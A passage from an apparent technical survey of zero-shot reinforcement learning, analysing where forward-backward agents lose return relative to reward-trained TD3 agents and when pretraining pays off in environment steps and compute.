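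DVFB had the best zero-shot returns on all 12 Control Suite tasks it was tested on, and the best fine-tuned returns on 10 of them. The other agents were also pretrained without rewards, so this ranking doesn't show how close DVFB comes to a reward-trained agent.

Sun and colleagues also found a case in which searching over $z$ would probably have achieved little. They pretrained FB on Walker using only experience that it collected itself. After a million steps, they sampled 20 task vectors and ran each policy four times, but none of the policies travelled far. When FB trained on an RND explorer's data instead, some of its policies covered long distances. A designer who wants Walker to walk would therefore need better data, because the family of policies FB learned from its own experience doesn't seem to contain one that walks.

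### Does the loss lie in z or in the policies?

For agents trained on broad data, at least some of the gap comes from the choice of $z$. To examine this more closely, Sikchi and colleagues kept the pretrained policy network fixed and trained a randomly initialized Q-network and task vector for 3 million steps. They did this on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped with both the true reward and its projection, using either the recorded data or new interaction.

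Optimising the projected reward on the recorded data already improved on the zero-shot policy, by about 10 to 15% for HILP and PSM. If pretraining were perfect, $\pi_{z_r}$ would be optimal for the projected reward and this step would not improve on it. The pretrained policies are therefore not quite optimal for the rewards their vectors represent. Sikchi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training all the policies at once.

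Optimising the true reward gave even higher returns, so the information lost in the projection also lowers returns. Optimising the projected reward with new interaction sometimes reduced returns, probably because the features predict rewards poorly in states that the recordings don't cover. This is a risk for any method that adapts without observing the true reward.

These experiments show that better policies were available, but not that the best available policy matches an agent trained on the reward. Testing that would require searching over $z$ until returns stop improving, then comparing the result with TD3 trained on the same reward with the same access to the environment. In Cetin and colleagues' narrow-data experiments, changing how the policies learned raised Humanoid's walking return from 10 to 794. A loss that large is more likely to come from the policies than from the choice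 of $z$.

### When does pretraining pay for itself?

Even with a gap, a zero-shot agent may be the better choice if there are many rewards. Pretraining becomes cheaper than training a separate agent for each reward once the number of rewards exceeds

$$N^*=\frac{C_{\text{pretrain}}}{C_{\text{task}}-C_{\text{use}}},$$

where $C_{\text{task}}$ is the cost of training one agent on one reward, and $C_{\text{use}}$ is the cost of inferring or adapting the task vector for it. When $C_{\text{use}}$ is small, this is simply the cost of pretraining divided by the cost of training for one task.

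Tirinzoni and colleagues pretrained FB-CPR for 30 million environment steps. Each new reward then takes about 12 seconds: 7 to relabel data, 3 to compute $z$ and 2 to run an episode. They trained TD3 separately on each reward, for 30 million steps each time. FB-CPR therefore uses as many environment steps as TD3 for one reward, and fewer in total for two or more.

| Method | Environment steps for 45 rewards |
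|---|---|
| TD3 for each reward | 1,350 million |
| FB-CPR without adaptation | 30 million |
| FB-CPR with 300 adaptation episodes per reward | 34 million |

The TD3 figure covers one training run per reward, but the published returns are the best of five seeds, so getting them took 6.75 billion steps.

Counting only environment steps leaves out the computation each step takes. FB-CPR trains $F$, $B$, a policy, and extra networks that compare its behaviour with human motion, with about 25 million parameters in total. The published layer sizes imply roughly 11 million for TD3. If the computation per step is proportional to the number of parameters, the break-even point rises to a little over two rewards. For the larger version of FB-CPR, with 288 million parameters, it would be about 26 if that model trained for as many steps, which is still fewer than the 45 test rewards.

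The formula also doesn't account for the zero-shot models' lower return. The smaller model reaches 61% of TD3's return and the larger one 72%, and TD3 may reach those levels well before its training ends. If TD3 needed only 5 million steps to match the smaller model, the break-even point at equal return would be six rewards instead of one.

Planning is another way to use computation after the reward is known. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested a planner that tries out action sequences in the real simulator. It achieved 18% more return than FB-CPR but took at least 30 minutes per episode, 150 times as long.

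Adaptation takes few environment steps, but not always little computing time. ReLA takes six hours on a Control Suite task, while *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* reports four GPU-hours for training an offline agent on one reward. The hardware differs, but if those times are roughly comparable, $C_{\text{use}}$ exceeds $C_{\text{task}}$, and pretraining followed by ReLA takes more computing time than training an agent for each reward, however many rewards there are. LoLA takes two minutes, so pretraining followed by LoLA would save computing time overall by the second reward, provided that the designer has a simulator that can reset the robot to any state.
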